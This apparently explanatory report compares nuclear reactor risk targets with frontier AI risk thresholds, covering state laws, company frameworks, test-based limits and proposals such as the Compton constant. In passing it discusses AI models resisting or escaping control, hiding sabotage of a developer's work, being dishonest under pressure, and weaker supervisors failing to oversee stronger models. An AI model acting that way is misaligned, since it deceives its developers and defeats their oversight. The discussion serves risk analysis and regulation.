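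A yearly rate also fits this risk poorly. Criminal gangs succeed or fail largely independently, so more gangs mean more chances of an attack. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so they share any hidden tendency to resist control. If reviewers see a 1% chance that a model has such a tendency, running a million copies does not create a million separate chances, because either all the copies have it or none do. The 1% is state-of-knowledge uncertainty about a single fact, and years of trouble-free use might reduce it only slightly if the tendency appears only in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

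Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but they have tested it in detail only on cyberattacks. Wisakanto and colleagues' approach is easier to apply to loss of control, because an assessor can trace how a system's abilities and access could lead to harm without assuming that anyone wants it. The assessor still has to choose a likelihood band, with even less evidence than for misuse.

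Touzet and colleagues argue for relying less on probabilities where the harm would be worst. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For reactors, those guarantees cover design-basis accidents. Developers cannot give comparable guarantees for today's AI models because they do not understand the models well enough. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. This approach would suit loss-of-control risks particularly well, although a proof covers only what its writers thought to specify.

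### How mature are the two fields?

In their 2016 guide for the NRC, Siu and colleagues pointed to practitioners, a research agenda and practical applications as signs of a mature field. Reactor risk assessment has all three, while AI risk modelling has the beginnings of each.

| Indicator | Reactor risk assessment | Frontier AI risk modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Specialists at regulators, national laboratories and plant owners | A few small research groups, with 22 experts at the recent workshop |
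| Research agenda | Known gaps in established methods, such as tsunamis and human error | Basic questions, such as which kind of model to use and how to test it |
| Applications | Decisions on plant changes, and scoring of near misses | Trial estimates that their own creators advise against using for decisions |

The difference in applications matters most for a numerical target. The NRC can compare two estimates for a plant because analysts largely agree on how to produce them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must model their most serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on what it means. One company could submit order-of-magnitude bands and another a distribution of yearly damage in dollars, and a regulator would have no agreed way to tell which company's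 AI was safer.

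## What numerical risk targets exist for frontier AI?

Lawmakers and AI companies have adopted several numerical thresholds for frontier AI safety, but none of the main ones limits the probability of a catastrophe. California and New York laws define how much harm counts as catastrophic. Companies set levels of ability at which they add safeguards, and at least one has capped how often its models may give bad answers in a test. Researchers have discussed limits more like nuclear safety targets, but no government or leading developer appears to have adopted one.

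In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could base these thresholds on a model's abilities, on estimates of risk or on other factors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a further condition, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This condition is close to the idea of a checkable target.

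### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's public archive, defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A cyberattack in which people closely supervised the model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition.

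People often shorten California's casualty threshold to 50 deaths, although it also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" but also adopts California's definition. An incident that killed five people and seriously injured 60 would exceed California's threshold but not the shortened version.

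New York's RAISE Act now uses the same wording and figures, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original set the human toll at 100 or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier draft of California's bill, summarised by the California Assembly, used more than 100. Choosing between 50 and 100 means judging how much harm to call catastrophic, without estimating how likely that harm is.

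Neither state attaches a probability to its figure. One analyst might put the chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 100,000, and both could call the risk foreseeable and material. Finland's definition of a large release in nuclear safety is similar, because it covers only the size of the release and regulators need a separate number for how often one may happen.

The laws require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set their own thresholds, and to follow it. They do not forbid developers from taking catastrophic risks. Each year, California's Department of Technology must review which models and companies the law should cover, and consider whether outsiders could verify that a model or company is covered. AGORA's copy of the law contains no similar requirement for the definition of catastrophic risk.

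After an incident, officials could count the casualties and add up the damage. Proving that a model "materially contributed" would be harder, especially if the attackers also used search engines, textbooks and other software.

### Levels of ability that trigger safeguards

Companies rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards regardless of the estimated probability of harm. Similarly, a driver may need a special licence for a lorry above a certain weight, and an inspector can weigh the lorry without estimating how likely it is to crash.

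OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model is High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

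Some of these thresholds contain numbers, but they measure speed or cost rather than risk. A model crosses one of OpenAI's Critical thresholds if it produces a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. A model also crosses this threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. Anthropic gives the example of training that normally becomes nine times more effective in a year. Two years' progress in one year would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

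Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

None of the three companies states an acceptable probability of harm in these frameworks. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets a far lower threshold of harm. Anthropic thinks developers should make a "strong argument", for example that using a model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards. It is also unclear how strong a "strong argument" must be, since one reviewer might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance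 of failure and another might insist on 1 in a million.

OpenAI comes closer to setting a probability limit in its newer document for regulators. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and won't release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It gives no figure for those levels, so a reader cannot tell whether an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of such harm would stop a release.

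Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, which it says quantify the risk across its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). Its policy requires the company to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk, but does not set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Until February 2026, the company was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because it feared that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

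Anthropic can now justify a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create. If that argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. The NRC also judges changes to a plant by how much risk they add, but it considers larger increases only if the plant's total risk is low enough. Anthropic has no corresponding limit on total risk.

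Two systems can have the same capabilities and pose very different risks. Suppose one company offers a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses to 1,000 vetted biologists, and another offers an equally capable model to anyone with an email address. Both models have crossed the same capability threshold, but a terrorist is much more likely to get access to the second. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) therefore called capabilities a proxy for risk, and thought it unclear whether companies' capability thresholds kept risk acceptable.

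Abilities are at least easier to test. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, but it works only if the company will apply it against its own commercial interest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The policy requires outside review if the trust asks for it, or if a report both covers models past the AI research threshold and leaves out information a reviewer would need.

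Companies can also change a threshold, or what happens when a model crosses it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of any model that reached its Critical threshold until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to that threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. This may have been reasonable, but OpenAI was deciding for itself which safeguards were good enough.

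### How often a model may misbehave in a test

A few numerical targets limit how a model behaves in tests. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set two conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that pressures a model to contradict the beliefs it otherwise states.

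These limits are easy to check. If a model refuses 59 randomly chosen restricted requests in a row, a reviewer can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 requests of that kind. A reviewer could finish this test in an afternoon. Anyone with access to the model can run the public part of MASK. To test restricted requests, outsiders would need xAI's questions or a comparable set.

But a model can meet both limits and still be dangerous. If it answers 1 in 20 restricted requests, just at the limit, someone who tries 20 different ones has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, provided the results are independent. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from this, an analyst would need to know how many people with dangerous intentions are asking, whether the answers would be enough for them to make a weapon, and whether anyone would stop them. The MASK limit is even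 harder to connect to catastrophe. A model that exaggerates a product's merits under pressure counts as dishonest, but that is weak evidence about whether it would hide an attempt to sabotage its developer's work. A developer could also lower the measured rate by training the model on similar questions, without making it more honest elsewhere.

Anthropic has made a related commitment to keep its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. A reviewer with access to both versions could try the same attacks on each. The results would show whether protection had weakened, but not whether the first version was good enough.

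### What Europe and the White House ask for

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from their most serious risks. They can express the estimates as numbers, ranges or words.

The companies also write their own acceptance criteria under the code, which sets no maximum probability. They define tiers of risk based on a model's abilities, and can add risk estimates or other measures. They must leave a safety margin, justify their criteria, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

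OpenAI's document for regulators, which is also its public summary for the code, sets out three tiers for cyberattacks. OpenAI says the tiers incorporate risk estimates, but the published descriptions cover only what a model can do. For instance, a Tier 2 model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A European official could ask OpenAI for the estimates, but would have no official limit to compare them with.

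In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls are procedures, such as rules on who must approve a release and what records the company must keep, so the standards will probably not include a limit on the probability of harm. They could still be useful, because an auditor could check whether a company followed them, much as inspectors could measure leaks from a containment building before anyone had calculated the risk of an accident.

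### Proposals to limit the probability itself

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a true risk threshold for AI might require that the probability of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage rise by no more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y blank because a society first has to decide how to weigh harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards. Raman and colleagues also offer a template for setting thresholds but decline to settle on definitive likelihoods.

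One way to set numerical targets for frontier AI is to borrow them from nuclear safety. According to Koessler and colleagues, British regulators consider the risk that a nuclear plant kills a given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in one equals the yearly probability of the catastrophe, so the same figures could apply.

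The result would be lenient. With about 8 billion people alive, a "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million a year would amount to an average of 8,000 deaths a year. It would also put at risk everyone who might have been born later. A limit meant for the neighbours of one power station accounts for neither, so a regulator who borrowed the number would need a separate argument for how much stricter to make it.

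Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers should have to show that their systems are acceptably safe before releasing them, as the builders of nuclear plants do. Regulators would still have to choose the risk limit and decide what counts as proof.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI more capable than people ends in humans losing control. The name comes from Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the American atomic bomb project. According to a 1959 magazine interview, Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of the bomb destroying the world above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculation, later rejected that account and said a reaction that destroyed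 the world was impossible.

Tegmark's estimate of about 90% for the Compton constant has a much weaker basis than Bethe's calculation of whether the atmosphere would ignite, which could rely on known physics. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports tests in which weaker AI models tried to supervise stronger ones in four kinds of game, with the models rated on a scale like the one for chess players. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead, the supervisors succeeded about 52% of the time in the game where they did best, and less than 14% of the time in the others. To accept the 90% figure, a reviewer would have to assume that supervising a real system is much like these games, and that developers will have no better method by the time they need to supervise one. The game results can't confirm either assumption. The constant also isn't a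 target, since a regulator would still need a limit to compare it with.

### Forecasts are not targets

Several people in the field have published their own estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be

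1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1% a year,

or about 10,000 times the British "broadly acceptable" level.

Hubinger was estimating a risk, not setting a limit on how much risk people should accept. If he lowered his estimate to 5% next year, that would not mean anyone had met a target, because none had been set.

Such a forecast would also be hard to turn into a limit for one company. Hubinger's 10% covers every developer and ten years of future models, and he judged current models to be low-risk. Those views are consistent if most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. A regulator assessing one model in December 2026 would need to know how much risk that model adds, which can't be worked out from the 10% alone.

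### The numbers compared

| Number | What it limits | Who set it | Evidence that would check it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing directly; it defines a catastrophe | California and New York | Records of the harm and of the model's part in it | State officials and courts, after the event |
| Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Nothing directly; it defines severe harm | OpenAI | The same kinds of record | Investigators, after the event |
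| A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Development without Critical-level safeguards | OpenAI | Dates and test results of successive models | OpenAI, or auditors with access to its records |
| Replacing all research staff at a cost within a factor of five | Release or use without stronger safeguards | Anthropic | Trials of AI on the company's own research | Anthropic, or outside reviewers with access |
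| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests answered | Harmful answers in a test | xAI | A few hundred test requests | xAI, or anyone with the model and suitable questions |
| Dishonest less than half the time on MASK | Dishonesty in a test | xAI | A repeat of the test | Anyone with access to the model |
| No rise of more than Y percentage points in the chance of X damage | Added probability of serious harm | Nobody; Koessler and colleagues proposed the form | A validated risk model and trials of what AI adds | Nobody yet |
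| The Compton constant, with no agreed maximum | Probability of losing control of AI | Nobody; Tegmark proposed calculating it | A tested method for predicting loss of control | Nobody yet |

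## Does a numerical target still mean anything if it cannot be checked?

Nobody can yet check a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and specialists disagree about whether such a limit is worth setting. Some think the number would be meaningful even without a record of accidents to support it. Others think it would mislead people, and still others would use it only to guide design, set capability thresholds or compare risks.

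### Probability as a statement of what someone knows

Most reactor analysts follow the Bayesian tradition, in which a probability describes what the assessor knows. An assessor who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1 in 1,000 thinks it is as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. Siu and colleagues compare a risk assessment to what a gambler knows about two dice. The gambler knows that seven is the most likely total, with a chance of 1 in 6, but isn't predicting a seven, so a roll of twelve would not prove the gambler wrong.

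George Apostolakis, an engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, defended such estimates in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He pointed out that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that people have to make decisions anyway. Engineers who avoided numbers still relied on probabilities when they added a backup to make a failure less likely, but they didn't know how much less likely it became. Before 1975, nuclear safety experts believed severe core damage was extremely rare and would be catastrophic. The Reactor Safety Study found it was more frequent than they thought and often less harmful.

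The trouble with this view is that assessors can disagree enormously. Suppose the target is 1 in 1,000 a year, and one assessor puts the risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Both may be honest, but the developer would pass or fail depending on which of them the regulator hired. Evidence would bring the two estimates together, as Bayesians usually reply, but very slowly. A reviewer who initially thought the two assessors equally likely to be right would, after ten years without a catastrophe, still give the first assessor a 47% chance of being right.

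Assessors also get almost no feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and within a year they can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance. A regulator could score AI risk assessors on related questions that are answered quickly, such as the size of next year's ransomware losses, and give more weight to those who do well. This would expose careless assessors, but someone who is good at estimating common events may be bad at estimating rare ones. An assessor would have to give a 1 in 1,000 chance to thousands of separate events before anyone could tell whether about one in a thousand of them happened.

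The space shuttle shows how much a track record helps in checking an estimate. Apostolakis mentions old studies that put the chance of failure as low as 1 in 100,000 per flight, and an early quantitative assessment whose 90% range for losing the vehicle was 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. By 2003, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the true chance had been 1 in 100,000, the probability of losing at least two would have been less than 1 in a million. At 1 in 76, it would have been about 44%. So 113 flights were enough to discredit the first estimate but not the second. There is no such series of trials for AI catastrophes, so an equally bad estimate of their probability could go uncorrected for decades.

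Apostolakis doubts that the old shuttle studies were rigorously peer reviewed, and he thinks nobody should base decisions on a risk assessment without such review. Independent reviewers can catch bad arithmetic and missing scenarios. But he also praised risk analysts for not rushing to give software failure rates based on "dubious assumptions". Frontier AI models are also software, and are much harder to analyse than the control programs he had in mind. By his standard, an honest assessor would have to give a very wide range or no number.

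### Choosing between the median and the mean

With a wide range, the result can depend on which number the regulator takes from it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the yearly rate of AI catastrophes lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, and the target is 1 in 1,000. If the distribution is lognormal, like the one in the earlier reactor example, the median is

√(0.000001 × 0.01) = 0.0001,

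or 1 in 10,000. The spread, σ, is about 2.8, so the mean is

0.0001 × e^(2.8²/2) ≈ 0.005,

or 5 in 1,000. By the median, the developer meets the target ten times over. By the mean, it misses the target by a factor of five. In the reactor example both were below the limit, so the choice did not matter.

According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC's staff considered two tests, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, before settling on the mean alone. Unlike the median, the mean rises if the assessor gives even a small chance to a very high rate.

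For AI, though, the mean depends mostly on the part of the distribution with the least evidence. In the example, nearly 90% of the mean comes from rates above 1 in 100, to which the assessor gives only a 5% chance. About 30% comes from rates above one catastrophe a year, which the past four years make very unlikely. Without those rates the mean would be about 3.5 in 1,000, and the developer would still fail. But if the assessor had put the top of the range at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the mean would have been about 3 in 10,000 and the developer would have passed. A reviewer could not determine from existing evidence which top of the range is right.

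A regulator who sets a target therefore has to say in advance which statistic must meet it. Otherwise a company could report a median of 1 in 10,000 without saying anything false.

### The temptation to estimate low

Koessler and colleagues worry that risk limits would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. The inputs are so uncertain that a company could get the result it wants and still make it look plausible. Suppose a developer's risk model multiplies ten uncertain inputs, and an unbiased estimate would be 1 in 1,000. If the developer lowers every input by a quarter, the estimate becomes

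0.001 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.000056,

or about 1 in 18,000. A reviewer could hardly object to any one of these changes, because the evidence for each input is vaguer than that.

A precise figure can also make people think somebody measured it. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where the experts had this worry about very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when the data behind them are sparse.

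Regulators could check a company's estimates themselves or require it to use outside assessors. Koessler and colleagues also suggest asking different people to estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate. But someone who sees only one stage cannot judge whether the stages tend to succeed together, and ignoring that tendency can make an estimate ten times too low, as in the earlier example of a five-step attack. Workshop participants also proposed that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it.

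Calling the risk "low" would also avoid false precision, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to understate the risk. A company that wants to release a model has as much reason to write "low" as to write 1 in 18,000. An understatement is harder to catch in words, because a reviewer can't check the evidence for each input, as they could with the ten inputs behind a number. And one reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 20 while another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000. Apostolakis notes that traditional safety rules had the same weakness, since they offered assurance that a plant would pose no "undue risk" but didn't quantify that risk.

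A range with reasons is usually better than a single figure or an adjective. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, asks companies to state the most risk they would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. It gives only partial credit for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers severity but not probability.

### A target to aim at

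A target can be useful before anyone can enforce it. The NRC took this view in 1986, when it called its objectives "aiming points", and it then used risk assessments mainly to add protection. In 1988 it required plants to be able to cope with a complete loss of alternating-current power for a set time, because assessments had shown how much blackouts contributed to the risk. It waited until 1998 to issue guidance on how owners could use calculated risks to justify changing their plants' requirements.

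Apostolakis says that in every industry he studied, engineers started out sceptical of risk assessment, then acted on the dangers it revealed, and only later trusted it enough to relax a rule. AI regulators could deliberately follow the same order, adding safeguards in response to worrying estimates long before they accept reassuring ones as a reason to remove any. Overestimating a risk would then cost money, but existing protections would stay in place if the estimate were too low.

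Much of the benefit in these cases came from the assessment rather than the target. Analysts assessed the risk from a chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah, during its construction. They found that vapour from the weapons could collect and ignite in an airlock that fed one of the furnaces. Engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock, which they could have done without any numerical limit on the risk.

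To set a numerical target, people have to decide exactly what they are limiting. Koessler and colleagues list choices such as which harms count, where they occur and over what period. A limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release would miss a biological weapon that took three years to develop. People also have to decide how to divide a limit between different dangers. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the sum of the three.

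If an AI regulator divided a limit of 1 in 10,000 equally between cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and dangers nobody has thought of, each would get 1 in 40,000. People would argue about whether the last share was big enough, and that would be useful, because a risk assessment that leaves out unforeseen dangers in effect gives them a share of zero.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express AI companies' thresholds in a common unit, expected harm per year, so that outsiders could compare and audit them. They built a working calculation for cyberattacks, but used their own illustrative assumptions for the number of attacks, the chances of success and the effect of restricting access. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support a number and identified what was missing. Researchers can use that result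 to choose their next experiments, but regulators have no number to enforce.

A target that nobody enforces is also easy to ignore. When critics complained that the early shuttle estimates were wrong, Apostolakis replied that NASA had done "very little, if anything" with them. The agency had no guidelines on what probability of failure was acceptable. The NRC's targets had more effect because the NRC could order plants to change.

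### Informing a release without deciding it

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that risk limits should help set capability thresholds, and that companies should rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may not raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on an electricity grid by more than 1 in 1,000. Analysts model how such attacks happen and judge that a system able to carry out a certain 20-step attack on its own would exceed the limit. That ability becomes the threshold, and the developer tests its models for it. The release decision then depends mostly on a test that other people can repeat, and much less on a new estimate of the risk.

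Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for having a risk limit. A limit puts different dangers in the same unit, so a company can be as strict about cyberattacks as about biological weapons. A company that sets the limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also leaves developers free to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally choose the limit, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

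The main argument against risk limits is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. It is also hard to say which of a general-purpose system's many effects a developer should be responsible for, and people disagree about how to weigh lives against benefits. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make that trade-off whenever they release a model, without saying so.

The best argument for setting thresholds with estimates that are too unreliable to decide a release is that there is more time to check them. Analysts can set a threshold months in advance, combine the estimate with expert judgement and a safety margin, and let reviewers examine it before a product launch depends on it. But any mistake in the estimate carries over into the threshold. If the threshold is 20 steps but a grid attack really needs only 12, a model that can complete 15 will be judged safe every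 time, and the consistent results will make the decision to release it look better supported than it is.

Koessler and colleagues also allow a company to keep a threshold that seems to permit too much risk if it has good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the ability brings large benefits. The estimates are so uncertain that a company can nearly always find such a reason. Someone outside the company would have to judge whether the reason was good enough.

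Work published since 2024 has mostly taken the same position as theirs. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds, and recommends that experts agree on them before the tests rather than debate them after seeing the results. Raman and colleagues set their recommended thresholds cautiously because they had no reliable risk estimates. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to inform the choice of thresholds, and state that their calculation does not determine whether a model is released.

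Jackson and colleagues think that estimates that leave out scenarios, as many do today, are useful for choosing between safeguards but poorly suited to setting thresholds. If that is right, today's estimates may not be good enough even for the limited role that Koessler and colleagues gave them.

### When the developer has to prove it

A stricter view is that a developer should have to show that its model meets the target before proceeding. Stuart Russell, for example, demands that developers prove their systems acceptably safe before release. The developer knows the most about the model and earns the profits, while the public bears much of the risk, so it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the developer.

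British nuclear operators have worked in a similar way since 1965, using safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term but often base the argument only on the developer having found nothing wrong with the model before release. That would not be enough in aviation, where an engine is safe to use because its engineers reduced the dangers at each stage of its design, and the final tests are only one part of the argument.

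If developers have to prove that they meet a numerical target, however, none of them can. By the rule of three, showing that catastrophes happen less than once in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without one, and no current risk model could justify the claim without that record. Requiring proof would in effect ban every AI model that might be capable of causing a catastrophe. Loosening the target from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 would make no difference, because developers could not demonstrate that either. People who favour such a ban can argue for it directly, without setting a target that developers only appear able to meet.

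The ban would not cover everything. The developer of a small model could show that the model fails at every important step of a cyberattack, which is much easier than showing that a capable model will never help with one. But this argument stops working as models improve. A developer could also reduce what could go wrong by starting with a few vetted users and giving the model no access to outside computers, though that argument applies only while the restrictions last.

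A model can be safe even if nobody can prove it, and keeping a safe model off the market does harm too. If it would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, the delay hurts patients. The NRC asks for what Siu and colleagues call reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and nuclear regulators have never demanded proof that a plant meets a numerical target. If the NRC had required an accident-free record long enough to prove that its target was met, no plant could have opened. It could rely instead on requirements that inspectors could check, but AI has few safeguards that are as well understood.

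A more workable burden of proof comes from British safety law, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues add that developers should record what they did about each danger, and that a named "risk owner" should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A reviewer could check much of this. For example, if a developer had left out a $1 million monitoring system that would probably have halved the risk of a serious cyberattack, the reviewer could ask the risk owner why.

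Critics call this standard vague, and a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still release something far too dangerous. British regulators therefore also set an upper limit and reject any risk above it, however expensive it would be to reduce. Regulators would again need an estimate of the total risk to apply that limit to AI.

### Comparing risks instead of measuring them

People can often compare two risks even if they can't measure either. The NRC does this when it judges a change to a plant by its effect on core damage frequency. Similarly, two AI risk models may give different estimates of total damage but the same top-ranked safeguard.

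Rankings are less reliable when they compare safeguards against different kinds of danger, because they then depend on the same absolute estimates that nobody trusts. Suppose one safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, which analysts put at 2 in 10,000 a year, and another would halve the risk of losing control of an AI system, which they put at 1 in 10,000 a year. The first looks twice as good. But if the estimate for loss of control is ten times too low, the second is five times better.

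Regulators could also set a target for how much each new model may add to existing risk. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this kind of limit for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. They want it stated as an absolute increase, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The regulator still has to decide what to compare the new model with. This baseline could be a world without AI, the company's previous model or the models that competitors already offer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers don't all use the same one. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies could also include models they expect competitors to release, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

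As with changes to a reactor, small increases can add up. Suppose that six developers each release five models a year, and that every release may add up to 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. If each model uses its full allowance, the total added in the first year is

30 × 0.0001 = 0.003,

or 3 in 1,000, although every release passed. If society was willing to accept only 1 in 1,000 in total, the tenth release would have used that up after about four months. The sum is smaller if new models replace old ones or help the same attackers in the same way, and it stays high if people can keep using the old models. A limit in percentages can be even looser. If each release could raise the risk by 10% over its current level, 30 releases could raise it about 17-fold.

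One remedy is a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the standard does not loosen each time a new model comes out. But it will become harder to apply as fewer people work without AI.

A regulator could instead keep a running total of the accepted increases in risk and stop approving releases when the total reached a cap. It would not need to know the initial level of risk, but it would still depend on the estimate for each release. If developers reported half the true increase every time, the real total would reach twice the cap before the regulator stopped them.
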